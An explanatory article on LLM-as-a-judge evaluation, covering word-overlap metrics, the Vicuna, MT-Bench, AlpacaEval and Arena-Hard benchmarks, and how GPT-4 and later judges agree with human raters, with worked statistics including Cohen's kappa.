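# GPT-4 as a Judge of Open-Ended Answers: Agreement with Human Raters, Biases and Limits

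## How GPT-4 grades open-ended answers

Most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a travel plan, a cover letter, or an explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old, has no single right answer. To compare how well chatbots handled such requests, developers used to pay people to read the answers or use a formula to measure how closely each answer resembled one that somebody had written in advance. In 2023, researchers began asking GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, to grade the answers. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge, and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

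### Why counting shared words fails

The instruction "Suggest a way to fall asleep faster" has good answers with no words in common, such as "Keep your bedroom cool and dark, and put your phone away an hour before bed" and "Try slow breathing: inhale for four seconds, hold for seven, exhale for eight."

Now let the bedroom answer serve as the reference, the prewritten text with which a formula compares every other answer. BLEU, a formula from 2002 for checking machine translation, works with runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words. For each run length n it takes pₙ, the share of the answer's runs that also occur in the reference, and combines the four shares:

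BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the answer is longer than the reference and drops below 1 when it is shorter. The breathing exercise shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. A piece of terrible advice, "Keep your bedroom warm and bright, and put your phone on loud an hour before bed," gets 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the reference contains 12 of its 16 words, 8 of its 15 two-word runs, 5 of its 14 three-word runs and 2 of its 13 four-word runs. ROUGE, a family of formulas from 2004 for checking summaries, does no better. The variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed, and gives the terrible advice about 0.77 and the breathing exercise 0.

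Chatbot researchers ran into this problem before GPT-4. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) describes a conversation in which one speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. A chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing, which is just as sensible but gets a BLEU of 0. The paper also compares the formulas with human ratings of real replies. On conversations from Twitter, the rank correlation between BLEU and the human ratings was 0.34 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system it was 0.12, which could be chance. When the researchers split the human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so the raters agreed with each other on which replies were good, but the formulas' scores largely failed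 to match their ratings.

Fiction is even harder to grade. In *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), BLEU's rank correlation with human ratings of machine-written stories was slightly below zero, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4 working without a reference. *SLIDE* (2024) tested dialogue and reported correlations below 0.4 for word-overlap formulas and above 0.7 for a GPT-4 judge on two datasets. GPT-4 had also generated the test material in both datasets, which may have inflated its results.

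BLEU's weaknesses may come less from its formula than from the use of a single reference. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had strong language models write up to five references for each of about 900 questions on which users had voted between two chatbot answers. With five references, BLEU picked the voters' choice 74.2% of the time, a few points below models trained specifically to predict such votes. Always picking the longer answer matched the voters 65.1% of the time. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%. Even with a good reference, it did poorly on mathematics, where two correct expressions can look quite different. These results make word counting look somewhat more useful, but the approach still needs a strong language model to write the references, though not to judge the answers.

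### The Vicuna test of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's servers, where the company offered fixed, dated versions called snapshots: gpt-4-0314 from March, gpt-4-0613 from June, and gpt-4-1106-preview from November, the first in the cheaper GPT-4 Turbo line. Researchers used these snapshots as judges until OpenAI withdrew them in 2026.

On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, LMSYS, a team of students and faculty from Berkeley and other universities, published a chatbot called Vicuna-13B together with GPT-4's evaluation of it. The team had made the chatbot by training Meta's LLaMA model further on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, which cost around $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported in its headline that the chatbot reached "90%* ChatGPT quality", and the asterisk led to a note calling the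 evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

The team had GPT-4 generate the test questions, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, coding and rough estimation problems. It collected answers from Vicuna, LLaMA, Alpaca (another model built on LLaMA), ChatGPT and Google's Bard. For each question, it sent GPT-4 a single prompt containing Vicuna's answer and one rival's answer. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reprints the prompt. It gives the question and the two answers, then instructs GPT-4 to rate their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and to give each assistant an overall score from 1 to 10. GPT-4 was to output the two scores alone on the first line and an explanation below them.

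The figure of 90% of ChatGPT's quality for Vicuna came from adding up GPT-4's scores. Over the 80 questions, ChatGPT received 693 points and Vicuna 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's total. The averages per answer were 8.7 and 8.0. This ratio can make a weaker model look closer to a stronger one than it is. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with LLaMA, which had not been trained as a chatbot, Vicuna received 694 points and LLaMA 513. By the same arithmetic, LLaMA had 74% of Vicuna's quality, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna scored at least as high as ChatGPT on 45% of the questions.

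Vicuna's total depended on which model it was paired with. On the same 80 questions, it scored 704 points beside Alpaca and 638 beside ChatGPT. When GPT-4 sees two answers together, the score it gives each one is partly a comparison with the other. The Vicuna team did not check any of the scores against human ratings, but it noticed that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks" and called the method neither rigorous nor mature.

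### Three ways to ask for a grade

Within months, members of the same group followed up with a systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which set out three formats that most later work uses. In each, a script inserts the question and the answers into a fixed template, sends the result to the judge, and searches the reply for a verdict in an agreed notation, such as a letter in double square brackets. A reply that does not follow the notation gives no usable verdict. In one of the study's tests, this happened with up to 3.8% of the replies from GPT-3.5 and from Anthropic's Claude-v1, and never with GPT-4.

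In pairwise comparison, the judge receives one question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The template from Zheng and colleagues tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. GPT-4 did not reliably follow those last instructions, so careful users run each pair a second time with the answers swapped. Direct comparison can pick up small differences, but the number of prompts grows quickly as models are added. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and 80 questions for every pair make 15,200 prompts, or 30,400 with the swap.

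Single-answer grading needs only 1,600 prompts for the same twenty models. The judge scores each answer on its own from 1 to 10, and two scores can be compared afterwards to get a pairwise result. Two answers that both get an 8 count as a tie, even if a reader would clearly prefer one, and GPT-4 produced more ties this way. The scale also has no fixed anchor, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed. With GPT-4, though, both formats agreed with human votes on about 85% of MT-Bench comparisons when ties were left out.

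Reference-guided grading adds a solution to the prompt for the judge to check each answer against. It is used because wrong answers in the prompt can mislead GPT-4 even on problems it can solve. In one test, GPT-4 correctly calculated that a customer's books cost $280. When it judged answers of $115 and $295 to the same problem, it listed the right subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct.

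To reduce grading errors, GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate request, without seeing the answers, and its solution was then pasted into the judging prompt as a reference. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases without the reference and in 3 of 20 with it. Ten questions is a small sample, but the drop is large. On a problem GPT-4 could not solve, this procedure would give the judge a wrong solution.

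A reference answer does not always help GPT-4 grade open-ended requests, because a good answer may look nothing like the reference. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without a reference on several sets of human preferences. On LLMBar, a set with deliberately misleading answers, a reference written by GPT-4 raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 79.9%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 67.7%. With stories, a reference written by a human reduced the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.33 to 0.25. Reference-based grading therefore suits questions with a checkable solution and can make judgments worse on others. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) still uses this format, testing judges with references and with references plus a written rubric, but it excludes one dataset from those runs for lack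 of suitable reference answers.

### Explanation first, score second

The Vicuna prompt put the scores before the reasons, and Zheng's templates reverse that order. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Putting the explanation first therefore lets it affect the scores, instead of only justifying scores already given. For example, a judge that has just written that an answer omits half the question will tend to mark that answer down.

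Wang and colleagues measured the effect of asking for the explanation before the score on the 80 Vicuna questions. Three of them labelled each pair of answers from Vicuna and ChatGPT as a win, a tie or a loss, and they took the majority label as correct. GPT-4 matched that label, ties included, in 52.7% of cases with the score first and 56.5% with the explanation first. The difference is about three questions, which is weak evidence by itself. The gain was larger with ChatGPT as the judge, from 44.4% to 52.6%. Averaging the scores from six sampled explanations raised GPT-4's agreement to 60.9%, at about three times the price.

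A more demanding prompt tells GPT-4 to answer the question itself before critically reading the candidate answers. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, this cut GPT-4's failures from 14 out of 20 to 6. It helped less than the separately written reference answer because GPT-4 could still see the candidate answers and often repeated their exact mistakes in its own solution.

People can also read and check GPT-4's explanations, which Zheng and colleagues count among the method's main advantages. But a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is sound. In one of their examples, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and praised the first as more detailed. When the researchers swapped the order, it praised the other answer as more detailed, and it gave plausible particulars both times.

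### From verdicts to a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, so developers can compare models tested at different times. In 2023 and 2024, three benchmarks made it standard practice to score models by GPT-4's verdicts, and a fourth, which used human voters, became the reference for checking them.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 handwritten questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge needs the whole conversation in one prompt because GPT-4 misidentified earlier replies when the researchers split up the turns. GPT-4 grades each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's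 result is the average of its 160 scores. In the original study, GPT-4 itself got 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. GPT-4's result left only about one point of the scale for better models. Vicuna's score was about 80% of GPT-3.5's, compared with 92% of ChatGPT's in the March test. MT-Bench used new questions, added follow-ups and had each answer graded alone.

AlpacaEval avoids that kind of fixed ceiling by comparing answers. The benchmark has 805 instructions from five existing collections, mostly single requests of moderate difficulty (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *AlpacaEval*). Each tested model answers all of them, and the judge compares each answer with one from the same baseline model, so the number of comparisons is proportional to the number of models. A script randomizes the order of the two answers.

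The result is a win rate, the share of questions on which the judge prefers the model to the baseline, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose the verdicts on five questions are win, win, loss, tie, win. The win rate is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 70%. Leaving the tie out would give 3 / 4 = 75%, so the result depends on how a benchmark treats ties. Changing one verdict from loss to win raises the win rate by 20 points when there are five questions, but by about an eighth of a point when there are 805.

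Version 2, from January 2024, replaced the all-or-nothing verdict with a probability. Before a language model outputs a token, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and OpenAI's servers could return those probabilities. In the new version, the judge replies with a single token that names the preferred answer, and the script reads how probable each of the two names was. If the five preferences above were 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the win rate would be their average, 62%, with the narrow last win counting as only 0.6. The maintainers dropped the judge's written explanation to make grading faster and cheaper, and were surprised to find that the change also weakened the judge's bias toward long answers.

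A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and GPT-4 beat it on 95.3% of the instructions, which left hardly any room for better models to score higher. Version 2 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a win rate of 23.6% for GPT-4 on version 2, which is lower because the baseline and judge changed, not because GPT-4 got worse.

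Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS launched in 2023, uses votes from its visitors instead of a judge model. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. The organisers turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The gap between two ratings gives the expected win rate, so a lead of 100 points on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Because real users bring their own requests, the Arena is the closest thing the field has to a measurement of public preference. Dubois and colleagues want their own benchmark to approximate it, but they call it a silver standard because internet users may reward surface features and overlook factual errors. It is too slow and expensive for a developer who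 wants to test a new version of a model every day.

Arena-Hard is meant to get similar information from a script. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) announced it in April 2024, and Li, Chiang and colleagues' *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) gives the full account. The team sorted 200,000 requests by Chatbot Arena users into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each request one point for each of seven qualities it showed, including specificity, complexity, the need for domain knowledge and the need for creativity. The team removed requests with fewer than six points and topics with a low average, then drew two requests from each of 250 remaining topics. The selected requests are mostly technical problem-solving, such as game development and mathematical proofs, so a model that is good at casual conversation has little chance to show it.

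For each of the 500 requests, the judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own solution. It then compares the tested model's answer with that of the baseline, gpt-4-0314, on a five-point scale, so a large loss lowers the tested model's score more than a narrow one. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A statistical model of the same family as chess ratings converts these into a win rate against the baseline. OpenAI's models were thus used to select the questions, provide the baseline answers and judge the results. Li and colleagues checked the question selection by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 200 requests with the majority opinion of three other language models, one of them also from OpenAI, and found 85.6% agreement.

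The table sets the four designs side by side, with the costs that Li and colleagues estimated in 2024.

| Benchmark | Questions | Opponent | Judge | Result | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | None | GPT-4 | Average of 160 scores from 1 to 10 | $10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate | $20 |
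| Chatbot Arena | Whatever users ask | Another anonymous model | The user | Rating | Very high |

### What a verdict costs

The method spread in large part because it costs less than human rating. In *AlpacaEval*'s tests on the same kind of comparison, a thousand comparisons cost $13.60 with GPT-4 and $300 with crowd workers paid $21 an hour through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. GPT-4 took about 24 minutes and the workers about ten hours. A GPT-4 Turbo judge cost only $5.50. In the much smaller test by Wang and colleagues, labelling 80 pairs cost $30 per human annotator and $2 with GPT-4, a similar ratio.

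Savings on this scale let developers test every intermediate version of a model and repeat a test when a result looks odd. The *AlpacaEval* documentation recommends the benchmark for this purpose, but advises against relying on it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

### GPT-4's scores as training data

At these prices GPT-4 could also grade answers in the quantities that training requires. Developers commonly improve a chatbot by collecting human preferences between answers, training a second model (a reward model) to predict them, and adjusting the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the human graders with GPT-4. They took about 64,000 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 received all four answers in one prompt and scored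 each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale for each score. In separate requests it wrote a critique of every answer. This produced more than a million pieces of feedback on some 256,000 answers. A reward model trained on these scores alone picked the answer that humans preferred in 66.8% of cases, averaged over four datasets. Adding human preference data raised this to 71.0%, and the researchers used that stronger reward model to improve a chatbot. A chatbot trained this way can pick up GPT-4's biases, and a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as its judge will then count them as improvements.

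## Agreement with human raters on single comparisons

GPT-4's verdicts are useful only if they mostly match the ones people would reach. The simplest check is to have people and GPT-4 judge the same pairs of answers and count how often they pick the same winner. In 2023, researchers did this for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and in both cases GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The strength of this evidence depends largely on how ties are handled and how noisy the human votes are.

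### The MT-Bench study

Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions: LLaMA-13B, two chatbots built on it (Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B), Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 itself. They recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, and paid them $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. They call the raters experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, though the raters did not necessarily specialize in the subjects of the questions.

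Each rater saw a question with answers from two unnamed models, read nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, and clicked a button for the better answer or for a tie. They were told to use the tie button sparingly. For some questions, such as those in mathematics, they could look at a reference solution. The study gathered about 3,000 votes.

GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The researchers then calculated how likely GPT-4 and a randomly chosen human rater were to give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question, and did the same for two different human raters.

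On the first turn of the conversations, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed in 85% of cases where both named a winner. Two human raters agreed in 81% of such cases, and random guessing would give 50%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the raters in 66% of cases and the raters agreed with each other in 63%, while random guessing among the three verdicts would give 33%. The second-turn results were almost the same. GPT-4 agreed with the raters in 85% of cases without ties and 66% with ties, and the raters agreed with each other in 82% and 67%.

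GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 85% of 859 votes, and the raters agreed with each other in 81% of 479. This four-point gap could be chance even if every vote were independent, and the uncertainty is larger because the same people, questions and models recur throughout the data. The results support the claim that GPT-4 agreed with these raters about as often as they agreed with each other, but not that it agreed more often.

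When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. However, raters saw GPT-4's explanation only when it contradicted them, so the test cannot distinguish sound explanations from persuasive ones.

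### What happens to the ties

The figure of 85% leaves out a large part of the data. Of 1,343 first-turn votes, it covers 859, or 64%. In the other 484, GPT-4, the rater or both had declared a tie. The published rates and vote counts are enough to work out roughly how all the verdicts were distributed:

| Who is compared | Same winner | Both say tie | Only one says tie | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
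| GPT-4 and a human rater | 54% | 12% | 24% | 10% |
| Two human raters | 54% | 9% | 24% | 13% |
| Claude-v1 and a human rater | 41% | 13% | 39% | 7% |

GPT-4 and a human rater rarely chose opposite winners. Far more often, one chose a winner and the other chose a tie. The same was true of two human raters.

With ties excluded, the row for Claude-v1 shows 85% agreement with the raters, the same as for GPT-4. But that figure covers fewer than half of Claude-v1's comparisons, because many more of them ended in ties, frequently after the model changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Excluding ties can therefore give a judge that decides only the easy pairs the same score as one that also decides many of the harder ones.

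The results were similar for visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena. Zheng and colleagues sampled about 3,000 of these votes and asked three models to judge the same conversations. GPT-4 agreed with the visitors in 87% of cases excluding ties and 64% including them. GPT-3.5 and Claude came close when ties were excluded, at 83% and 84%, but dropped to 54% and 53% when ties were included. The researchers also trained the small Vicuna-13B model on 20,000 Arena votes, and it reached 85.5% excluding ties and 56.8% including them. The Arena data has no figure for agreement between humans, because visitors write their own questions and nobody else votes on the same pair of answers.

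With much newer judges, most disagreements with people still involve one rater calling a tie. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares human preferences between research ideas with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on 150 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol gave exactly the same verdict as a person in 64% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 65%. Two people gave the same verdict in only 44%, though with a wide margin of error (30% to 58%). If only opposite preferences count as disagreement, the models agreed with people in 90% and 93% of comparisons, and people agreed with each other in 90%. By the same measure, the MT-Bench breakdown above gives about 90% agreement between GPT-4 and people, and 87% between two people.

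### Close pairs and lopsided ones

Agreement also depends on which models wrote the answers. Zheng and colleagues plotted agreement for each pair of models, leaving out ties. GPT-4 agreed with the raters around 70% of the time when the two models won about equally often, and agreement rose to nearly 100% as the gap between their win rates widened.

The overall agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. If agreement were 70% for evenly matched models and 98% for lopsided pairs, and each made up half of the comparisons, the overall rate would be 84%. The six MT-Bench models included some very lopsided pairs, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B.

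A developer comparing this week's version of a chatbot with last week's is comparing two very similar models, so 70% is a better estimate of GPT-4's agreement with human raters than 85%. Even 70% may be too high. On the 80 pairs of Vicuna and ChatGPT answers that Wang and colleagues labelled, GPT-4 matched the human majority only about 53% of the time, ties included. People presumably disagree more on close pairs too, but the plot doesn't show how often they agree with each other.

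### AlpacaEval's crowd workers

AlpacaEval had four crowd workers label each of about 650 pairs of answers, then measured how well various judges, including its own, predicted the majority view.

To score the humans, they checked whether each of the four votes matched the majority of the other three. Suppose three workers prefer answer A and one prefers answer B. The three A votes match the majority of the others and the B vote does not, so the humans score 75% on this pair. A judge that picks A scores 100%, because A has the majority among any three of the votes.

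*AlpacaEval* reports these results, among others:

| Rater | Agreement with the human majority | "Bias" | "Variance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | 28.4 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 32.3 | 8.2 |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | 0 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4 with LMSYS's prompt | 65.3% | 31.6 | 15.9 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 62.2% | 37.8 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 39.4 | 34.1 |

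GPT-4 agrees with human raters more often than a single crowd worker does, but only with the right prompt. The rule that scores 62.2% is more troubling, because it ignores the content of the answers and still comes within 3.5 points of a human. Its gain over the 50% expected from guessing is nearly two thirds of GPT-4's. The developers attribute this to the crowd workers, who often favoured longer answers and valued style over factual accuracy. A judge can therefore score well on this test partly by sharing those preferences.

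The columns headed "bias" and "variance" separate two kinds of error. To calculate variance, the developers ran the judge on each pair four times, randomly varying details such as the order of the answers, and counted how often one verdict differed from the majority of the other three. To calculate bias, they counted how often the judge's most common verdict on a pair differed from the most common human verdict. The rule that picks the longer answer has a variance of 0 because it always gives the same verdict. The humans have a bias of 0 by definition, since their most common verdict is the standard.

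Asking GPT-4 the same question many times and taking the majority answer would remove most of its variance, but the result would still differ from the human majority on about 28% of pairs. Asking more people, by contrast, brings the result steadily closer to the majority view. The developers point out that the 28% is probably somewhat too high, because four votes are not enough to establish what most people would prefer.

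### Why GPT-4 can agree with people more than they agree with each other

On both benchmarks, GPT-4 agreed with humans slightly more often than the humans agreed with each other. A judge can get this result just by being consistent, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 is the better rater.

In a simple example with two possible verdicts per pair, each person gives the majority view 90% of the time and slips at random otherwise. Two people agree on 82% of pairs, because either both give the majority view (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both slip (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). A judge that always gives the majority view agrees with each person on 90% of pairs. This is eight points higher because only one of the two raters can slip. The gap is largest when each person gives the majority view 75% of the time. Two people then agree on 62.5% of pairs, while the judge agrees with each of them on 75%.

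Zheng and colleagues make the same point with three raters who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so human agreement is one third. If GPT-4 votes A, its agreement with the raters is two thirds. Zheng and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a rater agrees with the majority vote on a question, which is the highest agreement with individual raters that any judge could reach.

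| First turn of MT-Bench | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a human rater | 85% | 66% |
| The human majority and a human rater | 90% | 81% |

GPT-4 does well against this limit when ties are left out, but falls 15 points short when they are included. The limit is a little too high because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. The study has only 1,343 votes for 821 majority verdicts, so the majority often consisted of just one or two people.

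AlpacaEval's procedure is fairer, since it compares both GPT-4 and the single worker with a majority of three, but it does not remove the single worker's mistakes. If all pairs were equally clear and workers made mistakes independently, the single worker's score of 65.7% would mean that each worker gives the majority view about 74% of the time. GPT-4's 69.2% would mean that it does so about 79% of the time, which is more often than one worker but less often than a vote among three workers, at about 83%. Real pairs are not equally clear, so these estimates are rough.

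In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), LLM judges also agreed with the human majority more than the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

Noise in human ratings can also have effects that a consistent judge fails to reproduce. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the project that supplied AlpacaEval's human labels, built simulated raters that matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, while another person matched it 66% of the time. Chatbots trained on human votes eventually became over-optimised, meaning that further training raised their score from the reward model but no longer improved their answers. Training on plain GPT-4 preferences did not reproduce this effect, but it did appear once the researchers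 added variability to the simulated raters.

Model judges sometimes agree with human raters less often than the raters agree with each other. In *GDPval* (2025), people with experience in an occupation compared pieces of work from that occupation, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, while a model trained specifically to imitate their comparisons agreed with them 66% of the time.

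### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

An agreement of 85% means less if two raters would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

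Suppose a person and a judge compare 100 pairs of answers. The person prefers model X's answer in 70 cases and model Y's in 30, while the judge prefers X in 60 and Y in 40. They agree on 80 pairs. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick X in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases and both would pick Y in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57, which means the two raters achieved 57% of the possible improvement over chance.

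With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found similar values when six people and a judge model decided whether chatbot responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with people in 86.7% of cases (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other in 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

When one label is rare, kappa can be near zero even if raters agree on most cases. Suppose two raters each flag 3 of 100 answers as harmful, but never the same ones. They agree on 94 answers, but chance agreement is 94.2%, so kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found this in a test of judges that look for rule violations by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation and about zero on two rare types, though it still agreed with people on most cases of those types. Because kappa depends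 strongly on how common each label is, kappas from different datasets are hard to compare.

### The 2026 audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used kappa to challenge the high agreement figures in this field. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judge models from nine providers, but not the original GPT-4. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, both released in 2024, to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers collected about 541,000 judgments and measured agreement with existing labels, consistency across repeated runs, and bias. They switched off or limited lengthy reasoning in models that normally use it before answering, so the results may understate what those models can do.

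The agreement analysis used three collections of answer pairs. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human votes. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs with one answer labelled as preferred and the other as rejected. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs with labels for objective correctness.

On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human votes in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. GPT-4o matched 83.2% of the votes and had a kappa of 0.45. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for. They write that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, so the usual agreement percentages greatly overstate how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.

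The arithmetic does not support this explanation. The audit describes MT-Bench as having three equally common labels (the first answer, the second answer or a tie), which makes chance agreement one third. An agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, or 0.70 if there were two equally common labels. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 71%. With two labels, this happens only if both raters use the same label more than 80% of the time. Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it. With two labels, raters agree by chance 50% of the time if they each use both labels equally often, and 82% of the time if they both use the same label 90% of the time.

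Correcting for chance thus accounts for about 15 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48. The paper's definitions suggest that the rest comes from how it handles ties. The percentages exclude every comparison that the humans called a tie, but the discussion of kappa treats ties as a third label, so the two numbers describe different sets of comparisons.

An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose humans prefer the first answer in 400 of 1,000 comparisons, prefer the second in 400 and call 200 a tie. A judge never declares a tie, picks each position equally often, and matches the humans on 85% of the 800 comparisons with a winner. It therefore matches them on 680 comparisons and gets all 200 ties wrong, so its agreement over the full set is 68%. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 40%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47. For a judge that matches 83.2% of the votes,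 as GPT-4o did, the same calculation gives 0.44, close to the 0.45 in the audit. The 20% share of ties is an assumption, but roughly that share would be enough to explain the audit's kappa.

RewardBench's labels contain no ties, so they offer a check. GPT-4o agreed with them 88.3% of the time. With two equally common labels, this should give a kappa of about 0.77, and the audit reports 0.75. The unexplained gap almost disappears when there are no ties to leave out.

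The audit's kappas for MT-Bench are also less alarming next to the 2023 figures. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement was 66%, against 33% for guessing, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. The same rough calculation gives about 0.45 for the human raters' 63% agreement with each other, so a kappa near 0.5 is about as high as the raters reached. It reflects how hard it is to agree on when two answers are equally good, and does not mean that the 85% agreement on comparisons with a clear winner was mostly luck. Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa along with the percentage is still sensible, provided that both numbers cover the same comparisons.

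In the audit, the newer models improved little on the older ones. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, although the first and last are almost two years apart. Noise in the human votes is a likely reason. If raters agree with their own majority only 90% of the time, even a perfect judge cannot match individual votes more often than that, and the scores of good judges cluster just below that limit. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, the same 21 judges' scores were spread much more widely.

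### How agreement varies by task and by rater

In MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, judges decide which of two chatbot answers is better overall. People also use language models to judge more specific things, such as whether a summary is accurate or a reply is safe, and agreement with human raters on these varies widely. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets with human labels, more than 70,000 items in total. They gave the models the human raters' original instructions where these were available. They measured agreement with kappa for labels such as "grammatical" or "not grammatical", and with rank correlation for scores on a scale.

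Where several people had rated each item, the researchers also estimated how well one person's ratings match those of the whole group. This estimate is a rough upper limit for a model's agreement with the group. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4 Turbo.

| What the raters judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers follows the instruction | Kappa | 0.84 | Not available |
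| The same, with deliberately misleading answers | Kappa | 0.58 | Not available |
| Whether a news summary is factually consistent | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of English–German translations (2020) | Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
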